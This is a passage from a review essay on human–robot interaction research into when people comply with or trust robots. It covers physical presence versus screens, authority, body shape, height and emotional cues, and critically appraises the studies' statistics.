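Saunderson and Nejat offer three possible reasons. People may not accept a robot as a legitimate authority, may find its behaviour domineering, or may feel that it threatens their autonomy. The last resembles what psychologists call reactance, the urge to resist pressure in order to protect one's freedom to choose. Someone experiencing reactance may refuse a robot's request that they would have accepted as a suggestion. The researchers also thought that men might be quicker to see an authoritative robot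 as a threat to their status or autonomy, according to the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*.

Roubroeks, Ham and Midden (2011) measured reactance directly in *When Artificial Social Agents Try to Persuade People*. Participants in their online experiment read advice on saving energy when using a washing machine. Some saw only text, while others also saw a picture or a short film of a robot. Those who saw the robot felt more reactance than those who saw only text, and controlling language also increased it. Social cues may therefore make advice more engaging but also give the reader somebody to resist.

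*What Happens When Robots Punish?* (Jois and Wagner, 2021) asked 40 people to sort coloured chips while wearing a robotic exoskeleton, a plywood frame strapped to the arms that could lock their joints. Participants earned a $3 bonus if they sorted 40 chips in two minutes. When they made a mistake or worked too slowly, a recorded voice told them to stop for ten seconds. In one of the two rounds, the frame also locked their arms.

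For half of the participants, the robot decided when to punish. For the other half, the experimenter decided and pressed a button, and the recording was in the experimenter's voice. The researchers told everyone truthfully who was in control, so this experiment had no hidden operator. Participants could defy the order and keep sorting, or try to work around the lock. They complied fully in 30 of 40 rounds when the experimenter punished them, but in only 21 of 40 when the robot did. Jois and Wagner suggest that people may not grant a robot the social authority to punish.

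This difference is less certain than it looks. The researchers had not planned to analyse compliance, and they counted each person's two rounds as separate observations. Their totals imply that 31 of the 40 people behaved the same way in both rounds, so the 80 rounds provide little more information than 40 would. With 40 observations, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in seven. The robot's group also made about two more mistakes per round, so they received more orders to stop, and ignoring one order was enough for a round to count as non-compliant.

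Stopping took time that participants needed to win the bonus, so carrying on was often in their interest. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people will disobey a robot than that they judge its advice well. Adults also mostly keep their own answer when a group of robots agrees on a wrong one, but this finding has the same limitation, since they may be ignoring the robots altogether.

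Studies of robot authority have had mixed results, according to McClurg (2025) in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*. Sembroski and colleagues found that people complied more with a robot that seemed to have greater authority than the experimenter. Hou and colleagues had people work with a human and a robot, and whichever had authority influenced them more. But Cormier and colleagues found that people doing a tedious computer task protested more when a robot ran the session than when a human did.

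In a public experiment described by Jois and Wagner, Mizumaru and colleagues sent a humanoid robot up to people who were looking at their phones while walking. The robot copied the path a human security guard takes either to help someone or to tell them off. More people complied when it approached as if to tell them off.

The passers-by may have responded because the robot was enforcing a rule they already accepted, whereas a robot that runs an experiment and fines people for wrong answers is not enforcing such a rule. If that is why they responded, people's response to an authoritative robot would depend on whether they think it has a right to give that particular order. Nobody has compared the two situations directly.

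Research on security robots fits this idea. Ye and Robert (2026) studied how fair treatment affects trust in robots that enforce rules in *Trusting Security Robotic Authority*. Clear explanations and consistent enforcement increased trust, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (2026).

A robot's explanation may take time to affect trust. In *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a computer firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them straight away. Their trust fell about as much whether or not the robot explained itself, but it recovered better afterwards if the robot had explained. Both results are about trust, which is often a poor guide to whether people will comply.

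### When refusing is the mistake

Ignoring an overbearing robot in a laboratory does a person little harm, but ignoring a fire alarm can be fatal. People still learn to ignore alarms, for understandable reasons. Suppose an office has one false alarm a month and one real fire in ten years. Over those ten years, a person who stays at their desk every time will be right about 120 of the 121 alarms, and each false alarm will strengthen the habit.

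Staying is still a mistake by the rule in the first section. If each evacuation takes five minutes, leaving for all 120 false alarms would take ten hours over ten years. Staying during the one real fire could be fatal. The person may know exactly how unreliable the alarm is and still undertrust it, because they give too little weight to the danger on the one occasion it is right.

People who have heard too many false alarms may not react to a real one, which human factors researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Designers often set alarms to go off at the slightest sign of danger because missing a real threat would be so serious, but this produces more false alarms. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley give the example of a 1987 train crash near Baltimore that killed sixteen people. Investigators found that someone had taped over the warning buzzer in the driver's cab.

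The nurses and doctors in Gombolay and colleagues' experiment recovered quickly from bad advice because they could check each new suggestion against the ward on their screen. An office worker who hears a fire alarm can't check it without getting up to look for a fire. When people can't easily judge whether a warning is right, they have to rely on how accurate earlier warnings were, so a long run of false alarms can reduce their trust for a long time.

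People may also drop a good adviser after seeing it make only a few mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this algorithm aversion. They asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether their pay should depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Participants who had watched the model work, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it than participants who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the human.

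Algorithm aversion is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of the Georgia Tech volunteers who followed a robot that had just gone into the wrong room. Unlike those volunteers, the forecasters had an obvious alternative in a human's judgement, and they had time to compare the two. A humanlike body does not seem to prevent this reaction. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that people grow more suspicious of a humanoid robot when it makes errors, especially if it is an expressive conversation partner.

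Berger and colleagues found that people often refuse good advice from AI systems. Equivalent evidence for robots is scarce, because researchers cannot observe people refusing good directions in a staged emergency where the robot is wrong. The closest case is the guide robot that most of a crowd ignored, even though it was helping people get out faster.

The labour-ward results give a rough idea of how much refusal could matter with a reliable robot. Suppose it makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 990 are good and 10 are bad. If staff made errors at the same rates as in the experiment, they would accept about one bad suggestion and reject about 95 good ones. Accepting bad advice would be the bigger problem only if each bad suggestion they accepted did, on average, more than roughly 75 times as much harm as each good one they rejected. Some bad suggestions on a labour ward would do that much harm,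 since putting a patient in the wrong place can be dangerous, while turning down a slightly better room may not matter at all. Staff would probably also accept more of both good and bad advice as they got used to a robot that was nearly always right.

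## The case that a robot in the room is followed more than one on a screen

The nurses and doctors in the labour-ward experiment accepted about as much bad advice from a robot as from a computer with the same voice. Researchers who think physical presence matters would have expected a difference. *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions* (Kidd and Breazeal, 2004) cites earlier studies in which a person, or even a computer, influenced decisions more when nearby than when far away. If the same is true of robots, people should comply more with one across the table than with one on a television.

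The most direct evidence is an experiment in which people were more willing to throw away a book when a robot in the room asked them to than when a robot on a screen did. Researchers who have reviewed dozens of experiments disagree about how general the effect is, partly because they have mostly compared what people think of robots, rather than whether people do what robots ask.

### The robot on the television

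Kidd and Breazeal's first experiment compared a robot, an animated copy of it and a human. Each was behind a panel with a slot about three inches by seven, so the 32 participants could see only a pair of eyes. The same recorded voice made all the requests, such as to move a coloured block off the table, and the same program moved the eyes of both the robot and the animation.

Participants rated the robot as more enjoyable, credible and informative than the animation, but no fairer or more reliable. They also had a stronger sense of sharing a space with it. Kidd reports average scores on this measure of 40.8 for the human, 36.1 for the robot and 30.8 for the animation. Many participants wrongly thought the robot could follow or react to their movements, but they did not say this about the animation. None of this shows that they would comply more with the robot. Nobody had much reason to refuse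 to move a block, and people responded about equally fast to all three characters.

In the second experiment, 82 people met a robot either across a table or on a television. About half ranked twelve items, such as a mirror and a bottle of vodka, by how useful they would be in a desert. They then saw the robot's ranking, could listen to its reasons and could change their own ranking. The robot's ranking was always the participant's own list, rearranged in the same way, so everyone disagreed with the robot by the same amount at the start. Kidd measured persuasion by how far people moved towards the robot's list. He also matched the two versions closely, so that the robot looked the same size on the television as it did across the table and its noisy motors were equally loud.

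The robot in the room persuaded people more, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. With only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Of the eight qualities Kidd measured, only one clearly differed: people thought the robot in the room was more altruistic. Even that could be luck. If presence had no effect at all, the chance that at least one of eight independent measures would pass the same strict test (p < 0.01) is

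1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 8%

Kidd and Breazeal concluded that it mattered little whether the robot was in the room. They thought people preferred the robot to the animation because the robot was a real object, while the animation was fictional. In their abstract they credit the robot's "physical presence", but their discussion makes clear that they mean its physical existence.

That conclusion depends on comparing two quite different experiments. In the first, the robot was a pair of eyes that asked people to move blocks, while in the second it had a face, leaned across the table and gave a lesson or advice. Kidd and Breazeal never directly compared the televised robot with an animated character, so they could not test whether people respond more to a real robot than to a fictional one when both are on a screen.

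### Throwing a book in the bin

Bainbridge, Hart, Kim and Scassellati measured what people did as well as what they thought. Participants did simple book-moving tasks with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on live video. The researchers looked at whether people greeted the robot, whether they cooperated with its ordinary requests and how much personal space they gave it. They tested trust by looking at whether people would carry out an unusual request, which Márquez Segura, Kriegel and colleagues describe in *How Do You Like Me In This* as throwing a book into a bin.

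People readily greeted the robot and moved books for it whether it was in the room or on video. When the robot was in the room, they were more likely to throw a book away and kept further from the robot. They also described a more positive experience in questionnaires.

Confusion about the robot's gestures cannot explain this result. A person who is unsure where a robot on a flat screen is pointing may well assume that it doesn't mean the bin, so the researchers included a version of the video with extra three-dimensional information that made the gestures unambiguous. People were still more likely to carry out the unusual request, and gave the robot more space, when it was in the room. Other differences between a physical robot and one on a screen might still explain the result.

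Presence may affect how willing people are to follow ordinary requests too, even though they followed these equally often whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. Nearly everyone may follow an ordinary request anyway, which leaves little room for presence to make a difference. Suppose that 98% of people would follow an ordinary request from a robot on a screen, and 20% would follow a strange one. If willingness follows a bell curve and having the robot in the room raises everyone's by half a standard deviation, these figures rise to 99.5% and 37%. A small experiment is much more likely to detect the 17-point gain for strange requests than the 1.5-point gain for ordinary ones.

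This matters for guide robots, which have to persuade people to take an unfamiliar exit. People are reluctant to do that, so a robot's presence would have the most effect on this kind of request, whether the robot is right or wrong.

The result is weaker evidence about trust, because participants probably had little to lose by throwing away a book that presumably wasn't theirs. Some may have thought the request was silly and complied anyway because refusing felt awkward.

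Márquez Segura and colleagues based part of their experiment on the request to throw away a book. They asked people to mark an exam paper in an office and leave it in a professor's mailbox, with help from Sarah, an assistant controlled by a hidden operator. Sarah was either a robot with a turtle-like head or an animated version of the head on a 42-inch screen. When participants asked where the mailbox was, Sarah directed them to a box labelled "Trash".

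Five of the 19 people with the robot put the paper in the box without question, compared with three of the 19 with the screen. Ten people told the robot about the mistake, and 13 told the screen agent. Both differences fit the claim that presence increases compliance, but neither is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in unquestioning compliance runs from about 16 points higher with the screen to 35 points higher with the robot, so the experiment is compatible with a large effect of presence or none. It also compared a robot with an animation, so even a clear difference could have come from the type of body rather than its presence.

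Some participants explained the mistake away. One said "He knows better", and others suggested that somebody had mislabeled the box. These explanations are similar to the reasons the Georgia Tech volunteers gave for following a robot through smoke, and participants gave them for both versions of Sarah.

In interviews, 26 of the 38 participants said they would rather work with the robot, and its presence was the reason they mentioned most. Each participant had met only one version and was imagining the other. Questionnaire ratings, including how trustworthy Sarah seemed, did not differ significantly between the two versions.

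### Reviews and meta-analyses

The broadest evidence that presence matters comes from *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015), a survey of 33 experiments. Robots in the room were more persuasive than robots on a screen, and people saw them more positively, whether the screen showed a video of the same robot or an animated counterpart. People also performed better with a robot in the room than with one on video.

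People responded no differently to a filmed robot than to an animated character when both were on a screen. Li concluded from this that the robot's presence matters and its physical body does not, which is nearly the reverse of what Kidd and Breazeal had inferred. Li's conclusion is better supported because it uses comparisons between filmed robots and animated characters, which Kidd and Breazeal lacked. But Li assessed the direction of the results without pooling their sizes, so the survey gives no estimate of how much more persuasive a robot in the room is.

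Deng and colleagues' review of 65 studies also favoured physical robots. According to *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), the review found that people perceived physical robots more positively than virtual ones, and that physical robots could improve performance, especially when the robot was in a superior or subordinate role.

Two more recent meta-analyses, which combine effect sizes statistically, are less favourable. In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues identified 34 studies that compared a robot in the room with a version of the same robot on a screen or in virtual reality. They expressed each effect as a correlation, where zero means physical presence made no difference. The pooled correlation was about 0.01 in size for how humanlike the robot seemed and 0.12 for social presence, and neither differed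 significantly from zero.

*Physically Present or Virtually Represented* covers 30 studies, with 1,944 participants, of robot acceptance, defined broadly to include trust, enjoyment and the intention to use a robot. The overall correlation was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.16. Trust did not differ significantly when the researchers analysed it separately. Any average effect of presence on people's attitudes to robots is therefore probably small.

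The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. Esterwood and colleagues report that an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues found that physical robots did better on objective measures but not on people's own ratings. That would fit the idea that people do more for a robot in the room without thinking more highly of it. Esterwood and colleagues did not find the same pattern when they pooled five studies, with 318 participants, that measured engagement through behaviour such as gaze or time spent interacting. The correlation was 0.17 in size, but the confidence interval ran from 0.61 in one direction to 0.26 in the other, which is too imprecise to rule out a strong effect.

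The five studies also disagreed with one another far more than chance would explain. About 88% of the variation in their results seems to reflect real differences between them, such as the task or the robot. An average over such different studies may not describe any of them well. Lionel Robert, one of the authors of the 2025 meta-analysis, thinks researchers need to go back to theory. The inconsistent results suggest that "we do not understand why embodiment matters", he said in UMSI's *Do robots need bodies?*

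Neither of the recent meta-analyses pooled results on compliance. Esterwood and colleagues sorted outcomes into 16 groups and analysed three: humanlikeness, social presence and engagement. People can look at a robot for a long time and still refuse its request, or throw away the book when asked even if they find the robot no more humanlike than its picture. The null results therefore weaken the general claim that presence improves how people experience robots, but they are barely evidence against the finding about unusual requests.

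### Why a robot in the room might have more influence

People may follow a robot in the room more than one on a screen because they feel more social presence or because the robot is harder to ignore. They may also find it uncomfortable to refuse a robot standing in front of them, or give more weight to one that faces the same physical danger. Each explanation predicts that a different change to the experiment would remove the advantage of the robot in the room.

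| Explanation | Change to the experiment that should remove the advantage |
|---|---|
| Social presence | Improve the robot on the screen until people feel just as much that they are with someone |
| Attention | Have everyone repeat the request aloud before deciding what to do |
| Discomfort of refusing | Let people decide in private, where the robot cannot see what they do |
| Shared danger | Tell people that the robot in the room cannot be harmed and has no information about the danger there |

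Researchers have often proposed social presence as the link between a robot's body and its influence. *Are robots social beings?* (2025) describes it as a factor in attachment, trust and social influence, but notes that researchers do not measure it consistently. Kidd's first experiment supports the idea that a robot feels more present than an animation, but his second does not support the idea that this depends on being in the same room. Participants in the teaching task rated how much the robot felt really there with them, and the televised robot scored slightly higher than the one in the room, though the difference could easily be chance.

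A robot's presence may help in some tasks by holding people's attention. Andriella and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to overlook or disengage from a robot's behaviour when the robot is physically there. They cite an experiment by Leyzberg and colleagues in which people learned more from a personalised robot tutor in the room than from a virtual tutor or a voice alone. But people can pay attention to a robot without taking in what it says. Márquez Segura and colleagues describe a health interview by Powers and colleagues in which people spent more time with a physical robot than with an animated one, yet forgot more. Attention is also a poor explanation for the book experiment, because people who did ordinary tasks for the robot on video must have been listening to it.

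The discomfort of refusing explains that experiment better. A person who is happy to move a book has nothing to refuse, so it makes no difference whether the robot is in the room. When the robot asks for something they would rather not do, they have to refuse it in person or comply. The participants also gave the robot in the room more personal space, as people do with strangers. In the health interview, people disclosed less to the physical robot than to the animated one, perhaps because they felt more exposed. None of these results is a direct measure of discomfort, and a stronger sense of social presence could produce all of them.

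In a fire, people might be more willing to follow a robot that shares their danger. They might reason that a robot in the same smoke has sensors there, or that its makers would not let an expensive machine roll towards the flames. But a physical robot can also be dangerous. When Márquez Segura and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would like the robot to move around, seven said they would find that scary. Someone who gets out of a heavy robot's way, or does what it asks because it might hit them, is complying out of fear rather than trust.

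### Tasks with safety stakes

Very little of this evidence comes from tasks in which a bad decision could hurt anyone. Participants moved blocks and books, ranked supplies for an imaginary desert, marked an exam, solved puzzles, and played chess and drums. Wrongly following the robot usually led to nothing worse than a lower score or mild embarrassment.

The closest evidence for an effect of presence comes from healthcare. Andriella and colleagues report that people in healthcare settings followed a physical robot's instructions more than a tablet's, and trusted and engaged with the robot more. However, a robot differs from a tablet in much more than presence, and following routine health instructions is different from accepting a doubtful recommendation in a crisis. A physical robot had no clear advantage in two simulated tasks with higher stakes, one on the labour ward and one involving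 a drone strike.

The emergency studies do not show whether people follow a robot more when it is in the room than when it is on a screen, because neither the Georgia Tech team nor the Merced team compared the two. An experimenter could compare them by putting either the robot or a life-size live video of it at the same junction in a smoky corridor, with arrows on the floor to make its directions equally clear in both versions.

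The advantage of a robot in the room may depend on which explanation is right. If it comes from the discomfort of refusing, it should shrink as the danger grows, because someone might throw away a book to avoid an awkward moment, but few people would walk towards a fire for that reason. If it comes from shared danger, it should hardly appear in a task about books and should be largest in the smoke.

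## The case that apparent competence and social behaviour matter more than a body

In the simulated drone strikes, a robot standing two metres away had no clear advantage over a life-size projection of it. People were more likely to change their minds if they thought the robot was intelligent. Results like these suggest that people follow a robot because it seems competent and behaves like a partner, and a robot on a screen can do both.

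The evidence that social behaviour matters comes from experiments that varied it, although many of the effects are small or uncertain. The evidence about competence comes mainly from ratings that people gave after deciding whether to follow the robot, so it is less clear whether their view of its competence influenced the decision or the decision influenced their ratings.

### Deciding whether to fire

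In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 students to identify targets for an armed drone. The students first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike can do. The researchers also told them that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so they could not avoid harm by never firing.

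Each student completed twelve trials. In each trial, eight aerial photographs of buildings appeared for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a wavy line for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The student judged whether it had shown enemies or civilians and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The robot gave its opinion, and the student judged the photograph and rated their confidence again. After a last comment from the robot, the student fired a missile or withdrew. Students never found out whether they had been right.

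The robot told students that it could analyse such images but made mistakes, and that the decisions were theirs. It could not actually analyse them, and it disagreed with each student in half of the trials, whether or not the student was right. A program, not a hidden operator, chose its lines. For 66 students, the robot was a physical humanoid 1.75 metres tall with an expressive face. The other 69 saw an animated version projected at the same height, with the same speech and gestures.

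Students reversed their judgement 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed and kept it 98.8% of the time when the robot agreed. Their first judgements were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8%, close to chance, when the robot disagreed. In 61.9% of disagreements, their final choice to fire or withdraw went against their first judgement.

Students' confidence started at about 55 on average. It rose by 16 points when the robot agreed and they kept their answer, even though the robot agreed at random, so its agreement wasn't evidence that they were right. It fell by about 9 points when the robot disagreed and they kept their answer. When the robot disagreed, students who switched to its answer had been less confident at the start (49) than those who kept their own (66), and they were no more confident after switching (48).

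The robot was sometimes right when it disagreed with the students, so the results show roughly how well they could tell its good advice from its bad. The reported averages imply that students gave way to the robot about 72% of the time when their first judgement was wrong and 53% of the time when it was right. That is a d′ of about 0.5, close to the 0.4 in Berger and colleagues' datasets and far below the 2.4 on the labour ward.

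Giving way was not obviously foolish, though. It makes sense to follow an adviser who is right more often than you are, and this robot claimed it could analyse the images. The main clue that it was guessing was how often it disagreed. Two judges whose errors are independent should disagree half the time only if at least one of them is guessing. But even a robot that was right 90% of the time would have about a one-in-six chance of disagreeing with a typical student in six or more of twelve trials. A student who noticed the frequent disagreement might also have decided that they were the one guessing.

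### How much presence could still matter

Holbrook and colleagues found no sign that the robot in the room changed more minds than the projection. They tested whether the robot's disagreement had a bigger effect, relative to its agreement, when it was physically present. They measured the difference in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't), and the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.44 to 1.20. If presence affected only how often people reversed their decisions after the robot disagreed, it could change a reversal rate of 58% to anything from under a third to over four-fifths.

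The interval is wide mainly because students reversed only about ten judgements after the robot agreed, too few for a precise comparison. The same analysis separately estimates the effect of presence, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.73. This estimate appears to describe the trials in which the robot disagreed, since ten reversals could not produce such a narrow interval. If so, the true difference in reversal rates between the robot and the projection is probably no more than about 18 percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed a difference of five or ten points.

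The projection was also as tall as the robot, looked at the student and reacted to every choice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that this humanlike behaviour may have masked any effect of presence. We can therefore learn little from their result about how a robot compares with a small face on a tablet.

The robot's presence may have slightly increased reversals by making it seem more intelligent. Students rated the intelligence of the robot in the room at 4.09 out of 5 and that of the projection at 3.86. If the correlation between intelligence ratings and reversals is entirely causal, this difference would add about five points to the reversal rate.

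### Seeming intelligent

The link between perceived intelligence and influence was fairly strong. When the robot disagreed, a student who rated its intelligence one standard deviation above average gave way about 71% of the time, compared with 58% for the average student. Students who thought the robot was intelligent also gained more confidence when it agreed with them.

Holbrook and colleagues then repeated the task online with 423 American adults and three animated robots. One was the humanoid from the first experiment. The second was a boxlike machine with cameras, and it used the same voice and words as the humanoid. The third looked the same as the second but, after explaining the task, gave its judgements only as text and did not react to people's choices.

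| Robot | Reaction to people's choices | Judgements reversed after disagreement | Rated intelligence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | speech, facial expressions and gestures | 67.9% | 4.00 |
| Talking machine | speech | 68.9% | 4.17 |
| Text-only machine | none | 65.1% | 3.97 |

Across the three robots, people's first judgements were right 65.0% of the time. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

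The humanoid and the talking machine had different bodies and gestures but almost the same influence. Adding speech to the machine raised reversals by 3.8 points. Holbrook and colleagues report that both talking robots had significantly more influence than the text-only one. However, their test compares reversals after disagreement with reversals after agreement, so it also depends on the latter, which were rare. With about 830 disagreements for each robot, gaps of three or four points in reversals after disagreement could easily be due to chance.

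Judging by the confidence ratings, the humanoid may have made disagreement more unsettling without making its answers more convincing. People who stuck to their answers when the humanoid disagreed lost 10.6 points of confidence, compared with 7.1 for the text-only machine. Those who gave way to the humanoid gained only 2.6 points, compared with 6.8 for the text-only machine.

People rated the robots' ability at this task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. The more capable they thought the robot was compared with themselves, the more often they deferred to it. This fits the rule in the first section that the decision to follow depends on how likely each side is to be wrong. People overrated a robot that was guessing, and they may have underrated their own memory, which was right about two times in three.

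However, people gave all of these ratings after the task, so they may have judged the robot intelligent because they had followed its advice. They also rated all three robots about equally intelligent, so the experiment did not vary apparent competence. A better test would tell some participants that the robot had scored 90% on similar images and others that it had scored 60%. McClurg mentions one experiment in which a robot's credibility made no difference to compliance, so participants might not follow the 90% robot more often.

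### Coaches that would not let people stop

The projection was an animated figure, so the drone experiment changed the type of body as well as its location. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring and colleagues (2021) varied the location without changing the body, by putting each coach either in the room or on live video. The coach was a woman, a Nao like the one on the labour ward, or a Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner disguised with a printed shell and a camera. There were six groups of ten people.

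Participants practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images and could ask to move on to a test when they felt ready, though there was no test. The first four times they asked, the coach urged them to continue, using prompts adapted from Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. In the fourth prompt, the coach admitted that their performance was sufficient but called more practice "absolutely essential". The researchers measured how long each person kept practising between the first request to stop and the fifth.

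People practised for 15.6 minutes with a coach in the room and 11.7 minutes with one on video. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in nineteen, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to eight minutes. After adjusting for how long people had practised before first asking to stop, the difference was just statistically significant. The number of images people examined did not differ significantly.

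Haring and colleagues call this a weak effect, but four extra minutes is a third more practice. The result is uncertain, but it favours presence. It includes people who had the human coach, so it is not evidence about robots alone. The researchers also excluded seven people who did not finish within the hour, some of whom may have been the most compliant.

A second study, with 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, put every coach in the room and added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall.

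| Coach | Humanlike appearance (0–100) | Extra practice, civilians | Extra practice, cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 21.5 min | 27.6 min |
| Nao | 46 | 9.6 min | 8.8 min |
| Baxter | 27 | – | 7.8 min |
| Roomba | under 1 | 9.8 min | 11.4 min |

The robots did not differ significantly in either study. Together, the two studies suggest that the Nao's humanlike body added at most about a minute and a quarter compared with the disguised vacuum cleaner. All the robots had the same voice and script, so this is good evidence that what a robot says can matter more than its shape.

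It is harder to explain why people practised two to three times as long for the human coach, who used the same script. Haring and colleagues suggest that participants doubted the robots' expertise, and several did complain that their coach's feedback was unhelpful, but the human's feedback was no better. Either people assume that a human knows more than she shows, or they comply with her for reasons unrelated to competence.

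### A health interview and a rabbit

In *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot*, Powers, Kiesler and colleagues had 113 people discuss their health habits with a robot called Nursebot. The robot was in the room, shown on life-size live video, or replaced by an animated copy on a monitor or a large screen. This is the health interview that Márquez Segura and colleagues describe, in which people forgot more of what a physical robot told them.

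People rated the robot in the room as the most competent and trustworthy, followed by the robot on video and then the animations. The effect on behaviour was much smaller. The robot in the room may have made people slightly more willing to say they would exercise, floss or eat salad in the coming week, but the difference was not statistically significant. When offered snack bars afterwards, people ate the same number of calories whichever version they had met.

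This is awkward for both sides. Presence improved people's opinions, including their opinion of the robot's competence, without clearly changing what they did.

Powers and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Yamato and colleagues in which a rabbit on a screen and a small robot rabbit each recommended names for colours. The rabbit on the screen influenced people's choices more, although they felt closer to the robot. So a robot's presence does not always increase its influence. But little is at stake in naming a colour, so the result may not carry over to safety advice.

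### Gaze, gesture and signs of fear

Haring and colleagues report that in *Designing persuasive robots* (Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu, 2012), people complied more with a robot's suggestions when it used its distance from them, its gaze and its gestures than when it used only vocal cues.

This supports the importance of social behaviour, but the behaviour needs a body of some kind. A life-size projection can look at someone and gesture, which a loudspeaker cannot, but only a robot in the room can move closer. Physical presence could therefore matter because it allows more social cues, and an experiment that gives the physical and non-physical versions the same cues would not measure this advantage.

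Robots can also use movement to show fear. In Moshkina's (2012) *Improving Request Compliance through Robot Affect*, a Nao robot guided people around a mock disaster site at Georgia Tech. The experimenter told everyone that the robot could sense things humans could not. Partway through the tour, the overhead lights went out. The robot soon said that the site was unsafe and they needed to evacuate, then asked the person to go to the exit.

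For some participants, the robot stayed calm. For others, it lowered its head, glanced about and spoke faster and in a higher voice. In a third version, it also crouched and put a hand in front of its face. After the direct request, people with the calm robot took an average of 6.7 seconds to reach a mark on the way to the exit, compared with 5.4 seconds for those with the nervous robot and 4.0 seconds for those with the one that crouched.

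The clearest difference came earlier, after the robot had said they needed to evacuate but before it asked the person to go. None of the 14 people with the calm robot moved towards the exit, while 8 of the 27 with a robot that acted frightened did. A difference this large would occur by chance only about one time in thirty. The robot's body, location and supposed abilities were the same in every version, so its behaviour probably caused the difference.

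The robot's behaviour mainly affected how quickly people responded. Half of those with the calm robot went past the mark, compared with more than 70% in each of the other groups, but the groups were too small to compare reliably. Moshkina also changed the robot's voice and posture together, so it is unclear which one people responded to. A robot that looks frightened when it is mistaken would presumably also hurry people in the wrong direction.

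### Voice and wording

In Holbrook and colleagues' online experiment, a voice that reacted to people's choices increased the machine's influence by at most a few points. A robot's wording may matter more. According to McClurg, researchers have found that people comply more when a robot uses negative rather than positive language, or appeals to emotion rather than logic. Social language has also worked better than purely functional language. But two experiments found no significant difference between a playful tone and a factual one.

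McClurg also cites a finding that people complied more with coercive language than with the offer of a reward. This is surprising given the evidence that controlling language provokes reactance, but the two findings may be compatible, because reactance is a feeling and someone can resent an order while obeying it. If so, a designer who measured only compliance would think that a coercive robot worked well, and would not discover the resentment until people had a chance to avoid the robot.

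The effect of a voice can also depend on the listener. According to McClurg, Siegel and colleagues found that men complied more often with a robot that sounded female, while the robot's apparent gender made no difference to women. This effect would be hard to use in a building with both men and women, and it would probably be unwise to rely on it.

### Body shape

A humanlike shape made little difference to the drone decisions or the extra practice, and McClurg lists four other studies in which it had no significant effect on compliance. In the virtual evacuation, however, more students followed the humanoid than the less humanlike robot (69% against 49%). Agrawal and Williams also found that people complied more often with a robot security guard when they saw it as more humanlike.

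A robot's shape can affect how much people trust it. Holbrook, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Physical anthropomorphism (but not gender presentation) influences trust in household robots*, asked how far people would trust robots with valuables, passwords, pets and children. The study did not measure compliance. According to The Debrief, a humanlike form was decisive for trust, while gender presentation had no effect.

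A robot's shape may also change how responsible people feel for a task they share with it. Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004), in *Whose Job Is It Anyway*, had people work with either a humanoid or a machine-like robot. Participants kept more of the responsibility for themselves when the robot was machine-like, especially if it was their subordinate. This could be a reason to prefer machine-like robots in safety-critical jobs, because people who feel responsible for the outcome may be more likely to check the robot's advice. The experiment does not show whether they would also reject more of the bad advice.

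### Height

Tall people tend to be more persuasive, but Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) found in *A Matter of Height* that a robot that looked like a small table on wheels was more persuasive when it was shorter. They built the robot from stackable modules so that they could change only its height, from 95 to 132 centimetres.

Forty-four students each did a short computer task and then sat in an armchair waiting for their course credit, believing the experiment was over. A robot driven by a hidden operator then brought them a tablet that invited them to answer 300 more questions, with the option to stop after every 25. Seventeen of the 22 students who met a short robot picked up the tablet, as did 15 of the 22 who met a tall one. But students answered an average of 133 questions for the short robot and 81 for the tall one.

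The result is borderline statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about zero to 105 questions. Students felt more discomfort with the tall robot but rated the two about equally competent. If the effect is real, it probably comes from how pleasant the robot was to have nearby. Faber and colleagues suggest that people may comply with robotic objects partly because they find them cute.

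Haring and colleagues' results also give no reason to build taller robots, since the cadets practised no more for Baxter than for the much smaller Nao and Roomba. However, neither experiment involved danger. People who gladly do a favour for a cute table may still prefer a robot they can see above a crowd when they need to find an exit.

### Whether the robot suits the job

One explanation for these mixed results is that people weigh whether a robot seems suited to the job. Goetz, Kiesler and Powers (2003), in *Matching Robot Appearance and Behavior to Tasks to Improve Human-Robot Cooperation*, contrasted this idea with a simpler one, that people will comply more with any robot that is attractive and cheerful. In their first study, people who saw drawings of robot heads preferred the more humanlike ones for more sociable jobs. In two further experiments, people complied more with a robot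 whose manner matched the seriousness of the task.

Holbrook and colleagues similarly suggest that a humanlike face added little in their drone task because people expect a machine with cameras to be good at remembering symbols on photographs. The researchers expect the face to matter more when the adviser has to judge a stranger's intentions or help in a negotiation. The household study fits this prediction, because looking after children and pets is partly a social job. Powers and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion about presence, recommending a screen character for giving out information or asking personal questions, and a robot in the room for a job that depends on a relationship, such as being a companion at home.

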